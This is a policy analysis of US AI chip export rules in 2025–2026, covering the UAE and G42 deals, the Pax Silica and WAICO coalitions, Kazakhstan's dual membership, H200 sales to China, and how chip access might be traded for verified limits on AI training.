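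The reports differ on the last condition. Freifeld (2026), describing a document that Reuters saw, reports that the draft included a possible requirement for either investment or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest buyers would have needed both. Under the first version, a state with good security but little money could have qualified.

The Commerce Department said on 5 March that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East. It denied that it was reviving the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Tom's Hardware notes that parts of the new draft would have been more burdensome than the old rule. The old rule let small buyers import about 1,700 H100s without a licence, while the draft would have required at least a quick approval for every order. But a GB300 has more than twice the computing power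 of an H100, so the draft's quick process would have covered somewhat larger orders than the old exemption.

A government website listed the draft rule as under review on 26 February and as withdrawn on 13 March. The notice included no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official quoted in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* said that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine American dominance in AI with national security.

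No single rule has taken its place. The July rule gave special terms to one country. The November 2026 rule dealt with rented chips and five countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's list of the main changes in the November rule includes neither the draft's size limits nor its investment condition.

The draft's idea of tying a company's access partly to its government's conduct returned in another form. In the five countries, BIS considers each licence application individually, and according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it takes into account how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The certification plan of Trager and colleagues would also make access depend on a government's conduct, but here the conduct is export control. The Commerce Department will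 also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from their countries in response.

The November rule also makes access conditional for longer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the owner starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers must tell their customers about this requirement. The rule shows that Washington is willing to set conditions on how chips are used years after their sale. Washington could use the same legal method to impose a safety condition, such as requiring authorisation before a very large training run.

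### Who changed policy?

| Offer or rule | Safety terms | Security terms | Alignment terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G42, 2023–24** | A general promise of responsible AI | Better protection of data centres | Leaving Chinese suppliers and investments |
| **AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025** | Approved companies' promise on human rights | Secure data centres; export controls that match American ones | Clean energy policy, loosely |
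| **UAE licences, November 2025** | None published | Security assurances and joint oversight | Matching investment in the United States |
| **American AI Exports Program** | None known | Security measures within the package | Buying American technology throughout |
| **Draft rule, March 2026** | None reported | Disclosure, inspections and government assurances | Investment in American data centres |
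| **UAE rule, July 2026** | None stated | A record of compliance with export rules | Military partnership; pressure on G42 to become American |
| **Rule of November 2026** | None reported | Limits on renting to Chinese companies; effective export controls | Easier terms for American-owned buyers |

The UAE has changed the most. After G42 ended its Chinese partnerships, the company and the government accepted American oversight of their chips, and Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. That would be a major concession from a national champion, and it would partly defeat the purpose of owning chips if the UAE wanted them in order to depend less on American companies.

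Malaysia also changed its policy, in response to the threat of restrictions, but has so far received no visible reward. In July 2025, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on chip sales to the country, Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Within days, the United States included Malaysia in its new licence requirement anyway. Washington could reply that the earlier permits had not stopped Chinese companies from using Malaysian data centres, and BIS may count the new measures in Malaysia's favour when it reviews applications.

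European governments changed little. They complained about their chip quotas, which Washington dropped more because of American politics than because of anything those governments offered.

### Safety rules nobody had to adopt

None of the published terms required a state to license its frontier developers, test their models or report large training runs. Much of the text of the Gulf agreements and licences is secret, so they may contain an undisclosed safety condition. But governments on both sides have described the terms at length and could easily have mentioned a promise to regulate frontier AI.

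The closest thing to a safety term came with Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, when the two companies assured the US and Emirati governments that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. This went further than most chip deals, but it bound the companies rather than the Emirati state, and "responsibly" can mean almost anything without a standard that defines it.

A month later, G42 went further by signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen signatories, which included the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Companies could sign whether or not they needed an export licence. G42 published its safety framework in February 2025.

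This suggests that Washington could easily have got G42 to accept a modest safety requirement, for instance by making the licences conditional on G42 following the framework it had already published. An enforceable duty with outside inspectors would have been a greater burden on G42 than a voluntary promise, and there is no evidence in the record of how much more it would have accepted.

The November rule does mention training advanced models, which it calls "super intelligence" models. Holland & Knight explain that a licence may be necessary if a data centre's customer trains such a model for a Chinese company. This part of the rule would not apply if the customer trained the same model for a Brazilian company, however dangerous the model was. The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting closed model weights.

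### What is an American promise worth?

A Brazilian company that began planning a large data centre in January 2025 would first have faced a national quota on chips. From May 2025 it could buy them without a licence. A draft in March 2026 would have required American approval for every order, and since November 2026 the company has needed a licence. Only the November 2026 requirement related specifically to Brazil.

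This is a serious problem for a buyer whose project takes years. If the buyer sees a 20 percent chance each year of a change that would stop its imports, it would put the chance of keeping access through a five-year project at 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This lowers p in the joining condition. Promises on safety would also be worth less to Washington if buyers expected little in return. The May 2025 rescission probably lowered q as well, because governments that had ignored the offer got freer access than those that signed would have had.

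The UAE, by contrast, did receive its chips, though late, and two months later it got better terms than its first licences had offered. Good relations with Washington therefore helped even while Washington's general rules kept changing. A government that draws this lesson will put its efforts into defence cooperation, investment and personal contacts rather than meeting a published standard, but an international safety agreement needs members that concentrate on meeting the standard.

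A state also could not be sure that giving up Chinese technology would keep its priority over China for chips. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review, which made sales of the H200 possible.

The legal form of the promises makes them easy to break. When BIS exempted its chosen buyers in the UAE in July, it changed the text of the regulations only for a less advanced class of chips. For the most advanced chips, as Mondaq points out, the exemption rested on a statement in the rule's introduction about what BIS would enforce. The November rule is somewhat firmer because it put the UAE's licence requirement and its exceptions into the regulations. But BIS can issue export rules of this kind without the usual step of first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and the July rule took effect four days before its official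 publication. A later administration could withdraw the exemption just as quickly.

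## Can a chip coalition hold when China offers another?

While the Commerce Department kept rewriting its licensing rules, the State Department gathered many of the same countries into a coalition called Pax Silica. It began in December 2025 and had 26 signatories by October 2026. In July 2026, China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both, and Washington has objected.

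### What Pax Silica members sign and receive

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries as signing the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Nine more parties, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union, signed at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October.

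Four of the five main supplier states are now members, and the fifth, Taiwan, is an observer, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Atlantic Council had noted that the Netherlands, home to ASML, preferred to stay outside despite repeated American invitations, but it signed in June. Together, the members and Taiwan could therefore run almost any of the chip agreements that researchers have proposed.

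The Declaration commits them to much less. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (Times of Central Asia, 2026) describes it as non-binding, with shared expectations about trusted supply chains, secure infrastructure, foreign investment screening and protection of sensitive technology. The framework also encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

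At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. It covers regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on AI research and infrastructure, and private investment in data centres, according to a Kazakh press release, Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, telling the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A signatory could still adopt narrow safety rules like those O'Keefe proposes, which exempt most models. But the Statement gives it no reason to, and a government that wanted to license its frontier developers might have to explain how licensing fitted with the Statement.

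In return, Washington has offered help with trade, training and investment:

- **Faster shipping.** A platform called Pax Pass would check cargo and speed up customs for AI goods passing through Panama. Helberg promised $50 million for it.
- **Training.** Stanford University and the State Department are developing courses for engineers and factory managers, called the Foundry School.
- **Investment.** Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the State Department plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains.
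- **Help with buying.** Members get what the Atlantic Council calls "concierge" services when they buy American AI products.

Much of the promised money may not be available yet. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project showed estimated funding of $0, although the department had promised up to $50 million. When Paraguay joined, the department's announcement named no projects, investors or construction dates, according to The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*.

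### Does joining bring chips?

There is no clear evidence that joining has made it easier for any state to get a chip licence. The Atlantic Council's account of the benefits does not include easier licensing. Help with choosing a product is no use to a buyer if the supplier cannot get permission to export it.

Singapore's experience suggests that membership offers little protection. It was a founding signatory, and on 15 November 2026 it signed a second Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that the Commerce Department released its new chip rule that day. The rule made Singapore one of the five countries with a new licence requirement.

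The UAE's access did improve after it signed, but BIS attributed this mainly to the country's help against Iran, its investments and its export controls. Kazakhstan will be a better test of whether membership helps. Well before it joined Pax Silica, its first national supercomputer was delayed while it waited for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. Kazakhstan now plans a data centre with 100,000 chips, and if the licences for those come quickly, membership may have helped.

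No known permission to buy chips depends on a state's membership in Pax Silica or its compliance with the Declaration, so Pax Silica is not yet a case of conditional access. Its members could introduce such a condition later because they control the supply.

### What Beijing offers and asks

China proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement in the same city on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Uzbekistan, and several African and Latin American states.

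WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, since it is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, but its duties appear vaguer. According to an official Kazakh summary cited by The Times of Central Asia, the treaty aims for civilian cooperation on AI, smaller technological gaps between countries, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The summary mentions no commitments on computing power, purchases, data or controlled technology, so neither bloc has publicly promised its members chips.

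China supplies technology mainly outside WAICO. Xi Jinping has promoted Chinese open-weight models as an option for countries that cannot afford the leading closed systems. *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites figures from the research lab AidData that China has given grants or loans to projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. At least 49 of those countries were not founding members of WAICO, which has only 28 besides China.

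So a state that stays out of WAICO can still download Chinese models and may still be able to borrow from China. This could change, because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. If it reserved those models for WAICO members, it would be putting a condition on access to them, much as Washington does with chips.

Beijing has not publicly asked members to leave American initiatives. Its foreign ministry opposes "exclusive groupings" in AI, and its embassy in Washington told the United States to stop urging countries to choose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the difference is practical, because China has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies. For now, China gets mostly political support. In an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua around 1 September, Kazakhstan's president,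 Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called for fair access to technology and said his country's approach was in tune with China's.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and earns roughly half its export income from oil. Its government wants AI to improve public services and become an export industry. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and its two main Kazakh-language models are built on open weights from the American company Meta.

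The planned data centre would be at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with its own power stations. In June 2026, the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements for it with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The minister expects a $10 billion investment and hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. By the calculation in the section on the suppliers' hold, a basic AI service for the whole population would need only about 2,500 chips, and the plan is for 40 times as many. Kazakhstan could probably provide that basic service without any coalition, but it could not build an export industry of this size without Washington's permission.

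Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and the next day President Tokayev spoke second at the conference there, after sitting beside Xi. RUSI attributes the decision to Kazakhstan's need for technology from both the United States and China and its wish to have a say in the rules.

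On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft urged governments to choose deliberately but did not name China. Its argument began, in the passage Stanciuc quotes, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, but at least ten of the 35 had not signed it, so the department was preparing to hold them to a commitment they had not made. A US official told Reuters that a state could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

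The letter was apparently never sent. Reuters could not find out when it would be sent or whether the text would change, and the State Department refused to comment. Azattyq Asia still described it as unsent on 7 September, and no later report of its delivery appears to exist.

Washington made the same demand in other ways, however. In late August Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state responsible for Central Asia, reportedly visited Astana and raised concerns about Kazakhstan's membership in both bodies. According to The Korea Times, the State Department was saying publicly by October that it would not trust a Pax Silica member that was "substantively engaging" in rival AI initiatives. That wording is somewhat looser than the draft. A government could argue that attending WAICO's meetings is not substantive engagement, and Washington could accept the argument if it wanted to avoid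 a break.

### How did states answer?

Kazakhstan made no public reply to the draft. According to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), however, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed four days after the Reuters report to develop an AI platform for research together, and the two countries are also working on models for managing water.

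Uzbekistan is a WAICO member, but Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that his country wanted access to both American chips and cheaper Chinese models. Indonesia has also joined WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, said the country should be able to belong to both groups. Singapore was considering joining WAICO in October. Even Japan, a close American ally, will not refuse cheap Chinese models for lower-risk uses, according to Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies.

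None of these states is known to have left either body because of American pressure. Kazakhstan has also faced no visible penalty. ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026) still listed it as a Pax Silica signatory in late October, and Kazakhtelecom had signed another agreement with Firebird's local company on 2 October.

A comparison of five states shows how loosely the blocs correspond to chip access:

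| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | Access to American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kazakhstan** | Signed in June 2026 | Founding member | H200s in both supercomputers; 100,000 chips planned |
| **Singapore** | Founding signatory | Considering membership | New licence requirement in November 2026 |
| **Indonesia** | Has not signed | Founding member | New licence requirement in November 2026 |
| **Brazil** | Has not signed | Founding member | New licence requirement in November 2026 |
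| **UAE** | Signed | Not a member | Exemptions for chosen buyers since July 2026 |

Singapore signed with Washington from the start but got the same new requirement as Indonesia and Brazil, which joined WAICO, Beijing's organisation. BIS based the requirement on the risk of diversion, so it may not have considered which bloc each country had joined. But a government deciding whether to leave WAICO would notice that staying out had not spared Singapore the requirement.

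### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

The signatories agreed to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that "hostile actors" could use to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks. The signatories also promised to help enforce one another's rules on access to both. For chips, this promise could matter more than anything in the original Declaration,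 because a smuggler caught in one member state often has partners in another.

The State Department proposed five working groups:

1. Policies that favour innovation.
2. The use of AI in important parts of the economy.
3. Cooperation on supply chains.
4. Safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security.
5. The security and resilience of AI.

The fifth would be the natural place to discuss dangerous models, but the published descriptions do not mention model testing or limits on training. Business Today reports that the members also want to share information about where their supply chains need more suppliers.

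The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, so the promise of joint enforcement covers only three of the five main supplier states. It also leaves out Kazakhstan, Germany and the European Union. The signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", and the absences may have more to do with who was invited than with any disagreement. Still, a chip agreement that depended on joint enforcement would need both the Netherlands and Taiwan.

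China's foreign ministry responded the next day that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI. The Declaration does not name China, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department presented Pax Silica at its launch as a way to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence to apply pressure. Some members may worry that the United States could do the same to them.

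### What can a middle power bargain with?

The Atlantic Council argues that Pax Silica chooses members for what they can contribute. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. Such contributions, like chips, give more bargaining power when the other side would find them harder to replace.

Kazakhstan is in a fairly strong position. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any country except Canada. American power companies could not quickly replace that amount. Kazakhstan also produces copper and titanium, and it plans to make gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. However, it would lose a lot of income by withholding uranium, and there is no sign that it has threatened to. Its minerals probably matter mainly because Washington does not want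 to push Kazakhstan towards China.

Gulf states can offer energy and a great deal of money, though Washington could find other investors for some projects. Paraguay has hydropower, which is worth much less to an AI company without chips. The Netherlands has the most leverage because of ASML's chipmaking machines, and it can also use that leverage outside Pax Silica through its own export licences.

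A state gains from joining both coalitions if the second membership is worth more than the expected loss from putting the first at risk. Suppose a seat in WAICO is worth 1 to a state and better access to American chips is worth 7, as in the first example of the joining condition. If Washington would cut off the chips with probability e, the state should join both only if 7e is less than 1, which means e must be below about 14 percent. If Washington would only expel the state from Pax Silica, and membership is worth 2, the state should join both if the probability of expulsion is below 50 percent.

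With these invented numbers, expulsion from Pax Silica is a weak threat compared with even a modest risk of losing chips. Washington has threatened expulsion. If it clearly threatened to cut off chips and states believed it, many would probably leave WAICO, since they could still use Chinese open models. But Washington would then have to be ready to cut off Kazakhstan, lose the chip sales and see a major uranium supplier move closer to China. Each month that Kazakhstan stays in both groups without a penalty also gives Singapore and others reason to lower their estimates of e.

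How much a state risks also depends on which sectors its Chinese ties are in. In January 2026, before WAICO existed, Helberg was asked about countries such as Kazakhstan. He distinguished minerals from chipmaking and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". A mine that also sells to China is a small problem for Washington compared with Chinese hardware next to American chips. In 2023, American officials pressed G42 to choose between Chinese hardware and American chips.

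G42 is also the best evidence that a state or company can gain from having ties to both sides. It could offer to cut its Chinese ties, while a company that had never dealt with China would have had less to offer. But a buyer can do this only once, and only if it is willing to drop the other side when the terms are good enough.

It is harder to show that Kazakhstan has won better terms by joining both. It signed the Firebird agreements in June, before it joined WAICO, and the record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment its officials report was for 2025, before it joined either. So far, we can say only that joining both has done it no visible harm.

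States with less to offer may have little room to try. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think alignment with the United States may be vital even for Britain and Germany, which need data centres and chip deals with American companies and have no powerful frontier models of their own.

A demand for loyalty would also complicate a safety agreement. It would raise k, the cost of the commitments, for every state that trades heavily with China, without making AI safer. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant who follows Central Asia, thinks the pressure could easily backfire and that on some issues Kazakhstan would not choose the United States over China.

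Kazakhstan has shown interest in safety rules from both sides. In October, Tokayev praised an accord on safety principles that leading American technology companies had signed under President Trump. According to Helsinki Times' *President Tokayev* (2026), he suggested that this "Washington Model" could become the core of a UN treaty and offered Kazakhstan as a place to discuss it. A chip agreement that admitted states based on their conduct on AI could take up such an offer, but might lose it if states had to leave WAICO first.

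## Can chips bring China into an AI agreement?

An offer of chips is less likely to win over China than any other state. American chip controls exist mainly to hold China back, so Washington would have to reverse part of its policy to make the offer. Chinese companies develop AI close to the frontier, so limits on training would force China to give up projects that a state like Kazakhstan never planned. China also makes its own chips, in small but growing quantities, so its alternative to an agreement is steadily improving.

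An agreement without China would leave out the second-largest AI developer and a possible future supplier for every other state that refused to sign. China's membership would therefore make everyone much more secure. It is much less clear how chips could help bring China in, and there are three main positions on this.

### Trade, layers or a joint regime

Belfield's proposal is compatible with a trade in which China accepts verified limits on AI in exchange for relief from the chip controls. The controls alone give China a reason to build its own chips but no reason to restrain its AI. Beijing has shown interest in such a trade before. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to an easing of the controls, according to former US officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Delay would weaken the incentive,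 because relief will be worth less to China once it can supply its own chips.

The main objection to trading export-control relief for China's participation is that relief gives a rival more compute to cheat with. In Gan's model, this made a pause break down sooner. Also, no leading power made such a trade in the earlier treaties.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, warns against relying so heavily on chips. Smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and countries increasingly compete on how widely they use AI, for which smaller models often suffice. The comment proposes keeping export controls and adding thresholds on training compute, limits on what users may run on a model and at what scale, and checks on who accesses frontier systems through the cloud.

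The three layers can fail together. A smuggled cluster in China that runs an open-weight model escapes the second and third, and probably the first. A violator who could evade each layer half the time would therefore get past all three more often than the one attempt in eight expected if the layers were independent. Chatham House's evidence shows that the controls have failed to stop Chinese AI, but it also accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute. They could still harm China enough that Beijing would make concessions to have them removed.

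The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs. The United States and China would lead the regime jointly, accept the same limits and deny chips to non-parties. China would get a veto and assurance that the United States had stopped too, so it would not simply be accepting American rules. Its chip industry, which could otherwise supply states that stayed out, would help enforce the agreement. This is probably the best answer to the problem of a second supplier, but it depends on both governments fearing superintelligence enough to halt. Chips would also be only a small part of China's reward, since it could not use them for large training runs.

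### What happened to the H200?

Washington has already relaxed one important export control. In December 2025, after trade negotiations with Beijing, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

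The formal rule, which introduced case-by-case review, followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions:

- **Supply.** Exports could not take production capacity away from American customers.
- **Volume.** Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- **Buyers.** Chinese customers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
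- **Testing.** A third party in the United States had to verify each product's performance and security.
- **Payment.** The chips faced a 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

The last two conditions are linked because a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, which makes it subject to the tariff. The payment of 15 percent of revenue mentioned in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* was part of the earlier H20 deal, from August 2025.

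Buyers also had to keep the chips out of military use, but none of the published conditions concerned the safety of civilian AI. An approved company could train a model of any size on its H200s without testing it or telling anyone.

The US government had reason to expect a cool response from China. In August 2025, Chinese authorities had told companies to stop buying the H20, which left the fate of about 700,000 promised chips uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. After Trump's announcement in December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings on the H200 and considered requiring buyers to include a set ratio of Chinese chips in each purchase.

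Beijing eventually let a few companies buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, for training models, and that Beijing wanted companies to run those models mainly on Chinese processors. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers. According to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

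That stockpile would add roughly 30 percent to the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. But a total of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would pay for 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales elsewhere or in other quarters, or the sources may be wrong.

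On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. Nvidia stopped even though it had the American licences, so sales had depended on the company as well as on Washington and Beijing. A government that promised chips in a treaty would need a way to make sure that a private company delivered them.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China. But prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted many more H200s than they could get. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier.

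The Chinese government would decide whether to join an AI agreement, and it values advanced American chips less than Chinese companies do. Buying H200s gives a company like Alibaba more computing power, but it may also take business from Huawei and make China more dependent on American technology. An offer of chips that companies would gladly accept may therefore do little to persuade the government to join.

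### What did Washington give up?

If Beijing can buy a chip, Washington can no longer offer it in exchange for a safety commitment. Selling a weaker chip can also make a stronger one less useful in negotiations. Suppose that access to H200s is worth 3 to Beijing, access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is worth 8, and avoiding a limit on training is worth 6. Beijing would accept the limit in return for Blackwells. But if it can already buy H200s, Blackwells add only 5, so it would refuse.

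Washington could ban the H200 again and offer to lift the ban, but Baldwin's argument about expectations suggests that Beijing would then see the offer as a threat. Beijing might restrict rare earth exports in response. The payment also gives the US government a small financial reason to keep allowing sales, since 25 percent of $2.4 billion a quarter is $600 million.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 licensing as an agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated, so the United States may have obtained trade concessions as well as money, though it got no known commitment on AI. Washington can refuse new licences, and it still bans exports of Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin line. Regular sales could even have strengthened its position by making Chinese companies dependent on chips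 it could later withhold, but Beijing's import limits kept that dependence small.

The H200 case doesn't show whether Beijing would accept limits on AI in exchange for looser export controls, because Washington apparently never asked it to. It does suggest that offering older finished chips would secure only modest commitments. Beijing would probably value chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory more, but suppliers also have the strongest reason to withhold them.

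### Did the 2026 talks connect chips with AI safety?

Chips were not part of the AI talks in September 2026, according to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. He attended the New York meeting where Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI risks, and said nobody had raised export controls. Greer also said the American side had taken controls involving national security "off the table" in that week's trade talks.

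At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither government's summary mentioned chip controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings found this strange, because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. Chan thinks Beijing has become more confident about making its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests that neither government can risk appearing to make concessions. If he is right, the two sides may have discussed more in private than they reported.

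The agreement left most details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the channel. On 10 November, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. But he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

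Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on rented chips. In its account of the hour-long meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI but did not address the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

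Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in deciding to launch a major military operation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not appear in any of the written statements from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

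Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, though he warned that China would then make its own. He presented this as American policy and didn't connect it with the guardrails. No published account of the September or November meetings appears to show either side proposing to trade chips for a commitment on AI.

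The two governments could reach these agreements without chips because they asked little of each other. When no chips are on offer, the joining condition reduces to r > k, meaning the gain in security only has to exceed the burden of the commitments. An incident channel imposes almost no burden and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A verified limit on training would impose a much greater burden, and relief from the controls might make a difference there. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December.

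### What would an exchange need?

A trade between rivals would have to begin with concessions that either side could quickly withdraw. The November rule gave Washington a large concession to offer. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's total AI compute by the end of 2026. Washington could restore some of this access through licenses and withdraw it if China broke its commitments.

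The exchange could then proceed in steps, with the United States accepting the same notices, inspections and limits as China:

| China's commitment | What China would receive | If China broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of very large training runs | Rented compute abroad for named companies | Data centres close the accounts |
| Inspections of declared data centres | H200s in batches, each after a successful inspection | The next batch stays with the supplier |
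| A ceiling on the size of training runs | A capped number of newer chips | Deliveries stop and the ceiling ends for both sides |

China would also need protection in case the United States broke its promises. China could respond by no longer providing notices or by sending inspectors home, but it could not take back what they had already learned. Early inspections would therefore have to reveal little, for example by measuring a data centre's power use instead of examining its software.

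Verification would have to cover the chips China already has, including those made by Huawei, and not just newly delivered ones. With 100,000 chips, about a twentieth of its stock, China could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. Companies with smuggled chips would be unlikely to declare them if that could bring American penalties on themselves or their suppliers, so an agreement would probably need some form of amnesty.

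Even good inspections might miss as many as 100,000 hidden chips, the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. With that many chips, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about four months, and one of 10²⁸ more than three years. The two countries could therefore enforce a ceiling of 10²⁸ much more confidently than one of 10²⁶, but the higher ceiling might not prevent the training of a dangerous model, especially as algorithms improve.

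In the United States, the hardest objection to answer would be that the chips would speed up Chinese military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Even if every buyer obeys the January ban on military use, a civilian company that gets an H200 may no longer need a Huawei chip, which the army can then use. The understanding on human control does not solve this problem either, because an army can keep a human in charge of every attack and still gain from better AI.

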